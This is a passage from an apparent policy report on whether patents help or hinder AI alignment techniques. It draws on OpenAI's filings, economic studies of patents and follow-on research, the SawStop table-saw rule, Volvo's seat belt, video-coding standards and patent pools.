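Other OpenAI filings come closer to alignment in the broad sense. PatentVest describes a granted patent on a platform for building custom chatbots, where a second model checks each new chatbot against OpenAI's policies before release. A pending application covers an agent that operates a computer, with a safety layer that checks the agent's description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. Another describes a model that flags violent, hateful or sexual material.

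PatentVest worked mostly from the patents' descriptions, which are usually broader than their claims, so the legal protection may be narrower than these summaries suggest. The analysis also shows little about Google, which has far more patents, including some from DeepMind.

### Patents as a deterrent

Many technology companies acquire patents mainly to discourage others from suing them. If company A sues company B, B can search its own patents for one that A infringes and countersue. Suzanne Michel, a Google patent lawyer quoted by Calvin and Leung, described the result as "mutually assured destruction". In 2011, at the height of the smartphone lawsuits, Apple and Google each spent more on patent litigation than on research and development.

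Keeping patents as a deterrent costs money. At the 2020 rates that Calvin and Leung give, a large company paid $12,600 in maintenance fees to keep one US patent in force for its full term, and Google had more than 50,000 active patents. Google would apparently have preferred a world with fewer patents. In 2014 it joined Amazon and Facebook in telling the Supreme Court that abstract software patents were "a plague on computer-related industries", but it kept applying for patents because its competitors did.

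When OpenAI began in 2015, its founders wrote that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world", according to Mondaq's *Content generating AI*. Its current policy is more guarded. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), first published in October 2024, OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively. The promise excludes anyone who threatens or brings a claim against the company, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

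OpenAI does not define "harm" in its patent promise, and a company that took its customers could arguably be harming it. MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) argues that the exceptions are so broad that little of the promise remains. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, suspects that the promise may be mostly public relations. IPKat takes OpenAI's haste to get patents granted as a sign that it wants at least the ability to enforce them. That haste would also fit a defensive plan, because only a granted patent can support a countersuit.

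Defensive patents do little against a patent owner who sells no AI products, because the defendant has no products to countersue over. *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) reports that lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law thought OpenAI was preparing for such suits as well as suits by competitors. Organizations other than frontier developers have since sued AI companies. The University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic in July 2026, according to Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026). In September, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five patents, according to *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026).

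### Secrecy as the alternative

PatentVest finds that OpenAI tends to patent what competitors can see and keep the rest secret. Anyone can watch how ChatGPT edits a document and copy it, so a patent on that feature is useful. A training recipe stays on the company's computers, and a patent application would reveal it in exchange for a right that is hard to enforce.

Secrecy has other advantages for a frontier developer. It requires no application, can last longer than 20 years, and covers data and know-how as well as inventions. Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues expected the Recentive ruling to make more businesses consider secrecy (*Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*, 2025). The later Desjardins decision weakens that reason for keeping new training methods secret, but it doesn't make infringement easier to detect.

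The main legal danger of secrecy is that it gives no protection against someone who discovers the same method independently and might even patent it. US law generally gives a defence against such a patent to a company that was using the method commercially at least a year before the other inventor applied.

A company cannot sell products made with a secret method for years and then patent the method once a competitor gets close. In Celanese v. ITC (2024), the Federal Circuit held that selling goods made with a secret process more than a year before applying for a patent rules out a US patent on the process. The same rule would probably apply to a developer that sells access to a model trained with a secret method, so the developer would have about a year from the model's release to choose between patenting the method and keeping it secret.

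Secrecy can also make hiring harder. According to Calvin and Leung, Apple had trouble recruiting machine-learning researchers because they wanted to publish, and it began letting them do so in 2017.

### The case for patenting

IPKat argues that patents fit well with transparency because a patent owner must publish the invention, unlike the owner of a trade secret. If a company would otherwise keep an alignment technique secret, a patent lets other developers study it, ask for a licence and look for other ways to get the same result. Outside safety researchers can check whether the technique is likely to work, and anyone can use it once the patent expires, after about 20 years at most.

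If the company would otherwise have published the technique freely, as OpenAI and DeepMind did with RLHF, a patent would add a fee and reveal little that the paper would not. Encouraging patents is therefore most useful for techniques that companies now hide. Those are often the techniques whose use is hardest to detect, so a patent on them is worth least to its owner.

A small safety firm with no model of its own cannot profit from a secret training method by selling a better chatbot. If it explains the method to a developer without protection, the developer can use it and pay nothing. If it files a patent application first, it can explain the method and still have something to sell. The application may also attract investors or a buyer for the firm. OpenAI acquired 16 patents with the chip startup Rain and four with the database startup Rockset, although the reports do not show how much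 of either price was for the patents.

Such a firm is safe from a large company's defensive patents if it sells nothing that could infringe them. But it may struggle to pay for a lawsuit, and the frontier developers it would have to sue are also its most likely customers. Those developers could avoid its licensing fee by using a published method that works nearly as well.

A firm has better prospects with a technique that customers can see working, such as a tool that monitors AI agents and stops dangerous actions. It can notice infringement more easily when competitors advertise the same feature. The firm could also charge for the software itself, so the patent would matter mainly if a larger company wrote its own version.

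## Do patents bring more research, and do they slow its use?

Companies patent so few alignment techniques that there is little direct evidence on whether patents increase this research or slow its use. Economists have studied both effects in other industries, mainly medicine and electronics.

### Medicines are the exception

A company that develops a new drug must test it on patients for years before selling it. Once the drug is on sale, another manufacturer can make the same substance cheaply, and US regulators let it rely on the original trials instead of repeating them. Suppose the trials cost $1 billion and each pill costs 10 cents to make. Without a patent, competitors would soon sell the pill for little more than 10 cents, and the first company would never recover the $1 billion. Patents suit drugs well because most of a drug's value lies in one substance, and a laboratory can check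 whether a competitor's pill contains it.

Most industries rely more on other kinds of protection than on patents. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. Managers estimated what share of their inventions had been effectively protected by patents, by secrecy, by a head start over competitors, and by strong manufacturing or sales. In most industries patents came last, while secrecy and a head start came first. Computer makers relied mainly on a head start, and semiconductor firms on both a head start and secrecy. Drug companies rated patents highly, but they rated almost every other kind of protection highly too.

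Secrecy was commonly the main protection for new manufacturing processes, as opposed to new products. A method for training an honest chatbot is more like a manufacturing process than a product, since customers see only the finished model.

The survey is a limited guide to AI because it covers manufacturers in 1994 and counts inventions rather than their value. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a firm might patent only a tenth of its inventions and still earn most of its profit from that tenth. They also didn't ask firms how much research they would have done without patents. The economist Edwin Mansfield did ask this in an earlier survey, and found that in most industries a lack of patents would have made little or no difference to most firms. Pharmaceuticals were again the clear exception.

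Yet firms in all 12 industries in Mansfield's survey patented at least half of their patentable inventions. Firms told Cohen and colleagues that they also use patents to stop rivals from patenting related inventions, to strengthen their position in negotiations and to avoid lawsuits. A rise in alignment patents would therefore be weak evidence that patents were increasing alignment research.

Even in medicine, patents reward some research much more than other research. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a long trial uses up years when the company could have sold the drug without competition. Suppose a company files just before its trials begin and would earn $200 million a year from the patented drug. A five-year trial would leave 15 years of protected sales, worth $3 billion, while a 15-year trial would leave only five years, worth $1 billion. The company may therefore choose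 the project with the shorter trial, even if the other would save more lives.

In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) looked for this bias in cancer research. Trials are shorter for late-stage cancers than for early-stage cancers or prevention. One reason, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*, is that drugs for late-stage cancer extend life by less, so researchers learn sooner whether they work. Budish and colleagues found that private investment is skewed towards projects with shorter trials, and that many years of life appear to be lost as a result.

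The fixed patent term may be only part of the cause. Their model also allows for companies that care too much about the near future, which would neglect slow research under any system that pays on success. The remedies they analyse include subsidies for long projects, changes to patent terms, and trials that measure an early sign of benefit instead of how long patients live.

### When an owner loses its rights

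Comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones is an unreliable way to tell whether patents slow follow-on research, because companies tend to patent their most promising inventions, which would attract more follow-on research anyway. Economists have therefore looked for cases where an owner lost its patent rights for reasons largely unrelated to how promising the invention was.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) studies the race to sequence the human genome, that is, to read the order of the chemical units in human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, released its own draft in 2001 and used contracts, not patents, to restrict the use of genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research but could not pass it on, and anyone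 who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it, and all of them had ended by 2003.

Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, out of about 28,000. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each of them, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Some of this gap arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first. After trying several ways to correct for this, Williams estimates that Celera's contract reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30%. A study of patented laboratory mice found a similar reduction.

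The cleanest test compares Celera's genes with each other. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict the year it was freed. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year. But knowledge of what the later group's genes do was still about a year behind when the data ended, apparently because of the extra year of restriction.

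These results don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company was founded in 1998, the public project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003. Finishing earlier may have been worth more than the research that Celera's contract discouraged. Some scientists may also have switched to other genes, so the loss to genetics as a whole could have been less than 20 to 30%. Williams suggests that, once Celera had entered the race, paying it a lump sum and making its genes free to use might have been better than letting it restrict them.

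Patents themselves can also hold back later work. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) examined 1,357 decisions of the Federal Circuit. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and some judges are more likely than others to strike down patents. Whether a patent survives therefore depends partly on chance, so the study could separate the effect of losing the patent from the quality of the invention. Striking down a patent raised the number of later patents that cited it by about 50% over five years. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new research rather than publicity about the case.

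The estimated increase varied widely by field. It was 178% in computers and communications, but Galasso and Schankerman found no statistically significant increase in drugs, chemicals or machinery. For drugs, they also counted later clinical trials and again found no significant increase. This is only limited evidence that there was no effect on drugs, because their central estimate for drugs is an increase of about 26%, and the true effect could be zero or much larger.

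The increase came from small firms building on patents that had belonged to large ones. When a small or medium-sized firm lost its patent, the effect was not significant. The study covers only patents valuable enough to fight over in an appeal court. It also misses follow-on research that nobody patents, and most alignment research is unpatented.

The largest release of patents in these studies happened in 1956, when the Bell System, which dominated the US telephone business, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all US patents in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other companies' patents building on Bell's inventions increased by 17% over the next five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only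 about 6% among large, old companies. The published version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and found that the increase lasted.

However, it occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so even a competitor that could use Bell's patents for free had almost no customers.

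Bell had already made the inventions, so freeing them could not reduce the effort that had gone into them. Its later work in the same areas declined, but by less than other companies' work increased. Watzinger and colleagues think the decline was small because Bell was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its investment. An ordinary company that expected to lose its patents might cut its research much more.

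### Why the effects vary

Sampat and Williams (2019) studied actual patents on human genes. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones and, unlike in the Celera case, found no effect on follow-on research.

The type of right probably explains part of this difference. Anyone can read a patent without agreeing to anything, but scientists had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its data, and the terms were unclear. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Surveys that Williams cites also found that restricted access to materials, data and software changed which projects biomedical researchers chose. For alignment research, this suggests that a vague licence on a data set or a model could do more harm than a patent on a method.

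The number of owners also matters. Suppose each negotiation over a patented method has a 95% chance of success. A product that needs ten methods from ten different owners then has only about a 60% chance of securing them all. Galasso and Schankerman found large effects where many firms held the patents in a field and products combined many patented parts, as in computers. Where a few firms held a large share of the patents, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

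A single powerful patent owner can block an improvement worth making, even though the owner and the improver could both gain by agreeing on a fee. This can happen because the owner often doesn't know what the improvement is worth. Suppose it would earn the improver either $10 million or $4 million after costs, and the owner thinks both are equally likely. The improver would always accept a fee just under $4 million, so that fee would earn the owner about $4 million. The improver would accept a fee just under $10 million only half the time, but that fee would earn the owner about $5 million on average. The owner therefore asks for the higher fee, and half of these worthwhile projects never happen.

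Asking for a licence can be risky too. A firm that wanted to develop a test from one of Celera's genes had to explain its idea to Celera, which was developing tests of its own and could have copied it. If a firm waits until its research is finished, it has already spent the money, so the owner can demand more. Williams cites a study in which only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were agreed before the research. Small firms are in the weakest position because they have few patents of their own to offer in exchange.

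Patents sometimes help follow-on research. If two firms could each develop an improvement but only one can patent it, both may decide not to invest, because the loser will not recover its costs. In Galasso and Schankerman's model, the owner of the original patent can solve this problem by licensing only one of the firms, which can then invest without fear of losing the new patent to the other. Galasso and Schankerman add that a patent can help a small firm raise money, a benefit that their study of cancelled patents does not capture.

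### Is an alignment technique more like a drug or like software?

These studies suggest that patents help most when it is expensive to prove that an invention works but cheap to copy it, and do the most harm when each product depends on many earlier inventions. Drugs and software differ in most of these respects.

| Feature | Drugs | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of proof | Years of trials before the first sale | Companies can test and release a product quickly |
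| Ease of copying | Easy once the substance is known | Easy for visible features, harder for hidden methods |
| Speed of change | One drug can sell for decades | Products may change every few months |
| Number of buyers | Many patients, often through governments or insurers | Often many businesses and consumers |
| Inventions in each product | Few | Many |

Most alignment techniques are closer to software in their **cost of proof**. A developer can try a new training method on a small model, measure the result and use the method in its next product without a regulator having to approve the method. Tests such as Petri are also cheap to repeat on many models. It is much harder to prove that a technique prevents rare catastrophes or will still work on systems far more capable than today's. Such proof could take years and require access to the most expensive models. A law requiring this proof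 before release would strengthen the case for patents, especially if competitors could rely on the first developer's evidence.

If alignment methods take years to prove, patents on them would also face the problem that Budish and colleagues found in cancer research. A company that patented a method in 2027 for systems that arrive in 2037 would lose half the patent's term before the method earned anything. An early sign of success might shorten the wait, but researchers would need to know that the sign predicts how a much more capable system behaves.

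**Ease of copying** depends on the technique. Anyone can copy a testing tool whose code is published, much as a drug manufacturer can copy a pill. Training methods are harder to copy, as outsiders found with RLHF, so their inventors have some protection without a patent. A patent would add less protection than it does for drugs, partly because the owner cannot inspect a competitor's model for infringement as easily as a pill.

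Alignment's **speed of change** makes it seem even less like medicine. Developers may abandon a method long before its patent expires, but even a short restriction can do harm. If losing access for one year sets research back a year, as it apparently did with Celera's genes, developers could train several generations of models without the missing knowledge. They would also pay a lot to avoid the delay. Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for data they knew would soon be free because, according to its head, Craig Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it".

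Alignment techniques have **few potential buyers** because only a handful of companies train frontier models. An inventor could negotiate with each of them, which should make agreement easier than in a market with thousands of users. But a small inventor would be bargaining with a few very large customers, and losing one could make the invention unprofitable. If the inventor is itself a frontier developer, its potential customers are also its competitors, and it may prefer keeping an advantage over them to collecting a fee.

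Each frontier model also combines many techniques for training, testing and monitoring, which makes it more like a computer than a drug. Few of these techniques are patented today, so developers don't yet face the long series of negotiations that slows work in electronics, but they might if patenting spread.

Who owns the patents may matter as much as how many there are. Galasso and Schankerman found that patents did the most harm to follow-on research when the owner was large and those wanting to build on the patent were small. This would be the situation if a large AI company patented a basic alignment method that small laboratories wanted to improve. They found no significant effect when the owner was small or medium-sized. A patent held by a small safety firm is therefore less worrying for follow-on research, and such a firm also needs the income more. The evidence comes from older technologies,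 but it supports treating large and small owners differently.

On balance, software is the closer comparison for alignment techniques. Patents would probably prompt little alignment research that developers would not do anyway, and broad patents held by large companies could slow a lot of follow-on work. The case for a patent is strongest when a small outside firm develops a technique that is expensive to prove, easy to copy and visible in use.

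### The developer that will pay least

A patent can do harm even if it discourages no research, because its fee can price out a developer. In the earlier example with three developers, a fee of $30 million excluded the one that valued the technique at $10 million.

The inventor could avoid this by charging developers different prices. Celera did so on a large scale, charging drug companies millions of dollars a year and universities and nonprofits between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. In the example, fees of $30 million, $30 million and $10 million would bring in $70 million instead of $60 million, and all three developers would have the technique.

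An owner can charge different prices only if it can tell its customers apart and stop those who pay less from passing the product on. Celera could easily tell a university from a drug company. Its ban on sharing data protected the higher price, but also left the scientist unsure whether it applied to her graduate students. An alignment inventor would find it harder to tell which developers value a technique most, because every developer has a reason to say it is worth little.

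A low valuation can also have different causes. A small company may have little revenue to pay with, while a large one may have plenty of money but doubt that the danger is real or expect other people to bear most of the harm. A discount for small companies would not apply to the large company, which could be training one of the most capable models in the world.

The safety tax also affects whether a developer adopts the technique. Suppose the third developer gains $10 million from the technique but loses $4 million because it makes the model slower. It would adopt the technique for free or for any fee below $6 million, so a $30 million patent fee would prevent adoption. If the slower model costs the developer $15 million instead, it would refuse the technique even if it were free. It would then adopt the technique only if somebody paid it to, if its customers insisted or if the law required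 it.

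## What happens when a safety rule or standard requires a patented technique?

Lawmakers can require a technique that some developers would refuse even if it were free. But if the technique is patented, developers who must use it can no longer refuse the owner's price.

### How hold-up works

A technical standard is a shared specification, like the one that lets any phone connect to any Wi-Fi router. Suppose a standards body wants AI developers to test whether their models hide their reasoning, and two methods would work. Method A is patented. Method B needs no license, but before license fees it costs each developer $2 million more to use than A. Until the body chooses a method, A's owner can charge each developer at most $2 million, because at any higher price developers would use B.

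The body then writes method A into the standard, and each developer spends $15 million building its training and testing systems around it. Even if the body later allowed B, a developer that switched would spend another $15 million on rebuilding and lose the $2 million advantage of A. A's patent owner can therefore ask each developer for almost $17 million. Only $2 million of that is for the invention, and the rest comes from the cost of switching. Economists call this hold-up. Developers who expect it may delay adopting the standard, which can reduce use before anyone has paid a fee.

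A standard-essential patent covers a technique that anyone following the standard must use. Many standards bodies ask their members to disclose such patents early and to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. "Non-discriminatory" means roughly that similar companies get similar terms. Most bodies leave "reasonable" undefined, and companies have fought over its meaning in court for decades.

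In the example, many economists would call $2 million reasonable, because it is the most the owner could have charged before the standard existed. Patent owners often prefer to cite what other companies have paid for similar patents, though hold-up may have raised those fees too. The two sides also disagree about whether to base the fee on the whole product or only on the component that uses the invention.

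A patent holder can ask for far more than a court finds reasonable. Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of every Xbox, or $6.75 on a $300 console, for its Wi-Fi patents, and the same percentage for its video patents. In 2013 a US judge set the reasonable fee at about 3.5 cents per Xbox for the Wi-Fi patents and about half a cent per unit for the video patents.

Some economists doubt that hold-up is common. Phones depend on thousands of standard-essential patents, yet they improved quickly for years as these patents multiplied. Patent owners complain of the opposite problem, "hold-out", in which manufacturers use an invention without a licence and pay only if they lose in court. Both the patent owner and the manufacturers faced such accusations over a table-saw brake.

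### SawStop and the table-saw brake

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and amateur woodworker, invented a brake for table saws. It senses when the blade touches flesh, stops the blade immediately and pulls it down into the saw. Gass founded a company, SawStop, and offered licences to the large manufacturers.

According to the appeal court ruling in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (Agee and Wynn, 2018), Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi had all shown interest by mid-2001. Ryobi had reached a preliminary agreement by January 2002, but all three had withdrawn by June 2002.

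Accounts differ on why most companies did not adopt the brake. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that they found it too expensive and feared lawsuits if it failed. Gass believed they feared that if the brake worked and one company sold it, people injured by other companies' saws could sue those companies for not offering it. In 2001 the manufacturers' trade group voted to pool test data and develop a rival system. SawStop sued the manufacturers for an illegal boycott in 2014, but the court held that SawStop had waited too long, and did not decide whether there had been a boycott. Agee and Wynn tell the story in the light most favourable to SawStop, as the law requires when a court ends a case before trial.

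One such injury lawsuit succeeded when a jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a floor installer who badly injured a hand on a $179 Ryobi saw in 2005. Gass testified that the brake would have added less than $150 to the price. Torruella (2011), in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.*, upheld the verdict and noted that none of the major manufacturers had yet adopted the brake, so liability alone had not persuaded them to license it.

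SawStop made its own saws instead. In 2003 Gass and others petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates the safety of consumer goods, to set a safety requirement for table saws. The agency formally began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) would have required every new saw to limit the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres when a probe standing in for a finger moves into the spinning blade at one metre per second. The agency expected the rule to prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with benefits exceeding costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. It also expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%.

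These estimates left out licence fees because the agency could not predict them and reasoned that a fee only moves money from one party to another. This is standard in cost-benefit analysis, but a fee still reduces safety if it makes a buyer keep an old saw without a brake.

Manufacturers and woodworkers objected that the rule would give SawStop a monopoly. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which speaks for small businesses within the US government, warned that most if not all small saw makers would leave the market. The agency that proposed the rule answered that it required a result and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it. At least two other systems existed. Bosch had sold a saw that used a small explosive discharge to retract the blade, and the Felder Group's system used electromagnets to pull the blade down before a hand touched it.

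A rule of this kind makes no patent essential in principle, but SawStop's patents covered designs well beyond its own. The company had already persuaded a US trade tribunal that Bosch's saw infringed two of them, and in January 2017 the tribunal banned imports of the saw. Bosch and SawStop settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back to the US market. Felder offered its system only on a model that cost more than $25,000.

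Feldman (2023), a letter to SawStop and its owner from a CPSC commissioner sceptical of the rule, asked for a commitment to license on FRAND terms. The agency had no such commitment on record, and Gass held more than 100 patents related to the brake by 2016. The head of SawStop's North American parent company had written in 2019 that working out licence terms would be "a futile exercise" until a rule looked likely. It is understandable that a business did not want to negotiate for nothing, but waiting meant that the agency had to decide on the rule without knowing what the patents would cost, and that SawStop could negotiate afterwards from a stronger position.

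In February 2024 SawStop promised to give patent number 9,724,840 to the public on the day a safety rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). Its chief executive said that opponents had identified this patent as their "key obstacle to offering safer saws", Woodworker's Journal reported.

SawStop's chief executive told a CPSC hearing that "we are not a gatekeeper" and declined to commit to licensing the other patents. In May 2024 the company sued Felder for infringing three of them. In *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, Feldman and Dziak (2024) took the lawsuit as proof that SawStop would use the rule against its competitors. Both were critics of the rule, but the lawsuit did target a system that the CPSC had cited as an alternative.

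Commissioner Richard Trumka disagreed. In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, he called the patent objection "a red herring", because the agency had already assumed in its figures that companies would struggle to get licences or have to invent their own systems. He wanted the rule to take effect sooner than the planned three years, during which about 150,000 more people would be injured.

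The rule never took effect. In August 2025 the agency, by then led by Feldman, announced it was dropping the proposal along with several others. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objected to rules that limit consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". SawStop's parent company is German. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) made the withdrawal formal on 29 September. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*.

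Patents were only one reason for the failure. Of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal, about 66 supported regulation, and many opponents wanted to choose for themselves whether to pay for a brake. But the patents made the rule easier to attack, and CPSC told commenters that it had no authority to license patents or control prices.

In the Clean Air Act, Congress gave US courts the power to order a patent owner to license an invention on reasonable terms if others need it to meet certain pollution limits, they have no reasonable alternative, and competition would otherwise suffer. An agency without such power could still ask for binding licence terms before it finishes a rule. SawStop, by contrast, promised terms under which it would give up nothing until the rule was in force.

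### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo chose to let competitors use its seat belt design. In 1959 the company began selling cars with a belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. One strap crosses the chest and another crosses the lap, meeting low beside the hip. The belt holds both the chest and the pelvis, and the wearer can fasten it with one hand. Other inventors had already patented belts with three anchor points, so Volvo's patent covered only Bohlin's arrangement.

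Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free. It gave up licence fees, but it still had a head start and a reputation for safety that helped sell its cars.

Free access did not bring wide use by itself. The United States required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only a little more than one American driver in ten wore a belt. The US patent would have expired in 1979 anyway, so a licence fee cannot explain such low use. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing a belt compulsory in 1970, and New York became the first US state to do so in 1984. Belt use in the United States did not reach 90% until 2016, 57 years after Volvo introduced the design.

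For seat belts to work, carmakers had to install them and drivers had to wear them. Some alignment techniques also depend on both the developer and the user. A developer could build a monitor for AI agents into its product, but customers might switch it off because it slows them down. Making the patent free helps get the monitor installed but doesn't stop customers from switching it off.

### Video coding and the web

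SawStop and Volvo each controlled one main invention, but a video standard may depend on hundreds of patents from dozens of owners. The video industry has tried several ways of licensing them.

MPEG-2, the standard behind DVDs and early digital television, had one main patent pool. From 1997 a manufacturer could license most of the patents it needed in a single agreement, at first for $4 per device. The fee was substantial for a cheap DVD player, but companies knew what they would pay, and the standard spread around the world.

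HEVC, a video compression standard completed in 2013, needs about half as much data as its predecessor for the same picture quality. By 2017 three pools were offering licences for it, and some patent owners had stayed outside all three. A manufacturer could pay one pool and still owe money to the others. One pool also sought a share of streaming services' revenue but later dropped the demand. HP and Dell have disabled the HEVC decoding built into the processors of some of their laptops. Neither company gave a full explanation, but licence fees are a likely reason.

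Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Netflix and others founded the Alliance for Open Media in 2015 to make a free alternative, AV1. Members license their essential patents on the standard without charge, and a company that sues over AV1 can lose its free licence. These companies could afford to give up fees because they earn their money from streaming, advertising and devices, all of which benefit from cheaper video. But the promise doesn't bind patent owners who haven't made it. In 2019 Sisvel, a patent licensing company, announced a pool of patents from other owners who say that AV1 uses their inventions, and Sisvel asks device makers to pay a fee.

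Since 2004, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages, has generally required companies that join a working group to license their essential patents on the group's standard free of charge. An earlier draft of the policy would have allowed standards that carried fees, and web developers protested in large numbers. A company can still hold back a particular patent, but it must normally say so within 150 days of the first public draft. The group can then design around the patent before anyone has built products that depend on it, which removes most of the danger of hold-up.

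This policy doesn't bind outsiders either. In 2003 a jury ordered Microsoft to pay $521 million for infringing a patent on running interactive programs inside web pages. The patent belonged to the University of California, which had licensed it to a small company called Eolas. The W3C feared that web pages everywhere would have to change and asked the US Patent Office to re-examine the patent. The patent survived that review. Another jury found Eolas's web patents invalid, but not until 2012.

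### AI standards and codes

Few of the AI standards and codes in force or in draft in 2025 and 2026 require a particular alignment technique. Most require developers to assess risks, test their models, keep records and put someone in charge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks but does not specify how to train a model.

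| Standard or code | Could it require a particular technique? | Patent policy |
|---|---|---|
| European standards supporting the EU AI Act, from CEN and CENELEC | Yes, if a standard names a specific test or safeguard | Free or FRAND licences |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Unlikely, as it covers management | Free or FRAND licences |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Indirectly, by asking for "state-of-the-art" methods | No promise to license |
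| EU code on marking AI-generated content, drafted from December 2025 | Yes, for labels and watermarks | No general promise to license |
| China's standard for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 | Yes, for labels hidden in a file's data | Mandatory standards should generally avoid patents |

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing detailed standards for AI systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the EU formally recognises one, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company that uses another method has to do more to prove that it complies, so a patented technique in the standard could become hard to avoid in practice.

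Under the policy that CEN and CENELEC share with the international bodies ISO and IEC, the owner of an essential patent can license it for free, license it on FRAND terms, or refuse to license it. If the owner refuses, the standard must not depend on the patent. This prevents an owner from blocking a standard outright, but leaves the argument over "reasonable" fees for later.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI matters more for frontier developers. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations of the most capable models and gives examples of suitable methods, including model organisms (small misbehaving models built for study) and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Signatories can choose among these methods, so no patent is essential today. But if one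 patented test became clearly better than the rest, regulators could come to expect it, and the code would not oblige its owner to license it.

Watermarks, hidden signals that identify a picture or text as AI-generated, are a closer match to the saw brake. The EU's draft code on marking content names them as one of the methods that developers should combine, though they are not an alignment technique. Companies such as Digimarc have been patenting watermarking methods for decades. A developer could choose a different watermark, just as a saw maker could choose a different brake, but might still face a lawsuit over a broad patent.

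Hold-up over alignment techniques is a small risk for now because companies have patented so few of them. This also makes it easier to prevent now. Frontier developers would give up little by promising free licences for any technique that a safety standard requires, because they earn their money from AI products, much as AV1's backers earn theirs from video services. OpenAI's promise to use its patents only defensively would not be enough, because a company building to a standard needs a licence it can rely on even if it competes with the patent owner.

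A free-licensing rule would work much less well for a small firm that sells only safety techniques. The firm would earn nothing if the standard used its method, so it might stay out of the standards body and keep the right to sue. The standards body could offer the firm FRAND terms with a maximum fee agreed before the vote, or a government could buy the patent and open it to everyone. In the earlier example, a fee of $2 million per developer would match what method A was worth to each of them before the standard locked them in.

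## What do patent pools and patent pledges achieve?

A maximum fee agreed in advance limits the cost of one patent, but a developer that needs patents from several owners still has to negotiate with each of them. A patent pool replaces those negotiations with a single licence, and a patent pledge removes the need to negotiate. Both make existing inventions easier to use, but their effect on research is less certain, because a pool lets competitors act together and a pledge brings its owner no licence income.

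### Why two owners charge more than one

Suppose a monitor for AI agents needs two patented methods, each with a different owner. If the licences were free, 100 developers would build the monitor, and every extra $1,000 in total fees makes one of them give up. If the owners charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, in thousands of dollars, then $100-p_1-p_2$ developers buy both licences, and the first owner earns

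$$p_1\times(100-p_1-p_2)$$

If the second owner charges $p_2$, the first earns most by charging $(100-p_2)/2$. The second owner makes the same calculation, and the only fees that neither wants to change are 33.3 each. A developer then pays 66.7 in total, about 33 developers buy the licences, and each owner earns about $1.1 million.

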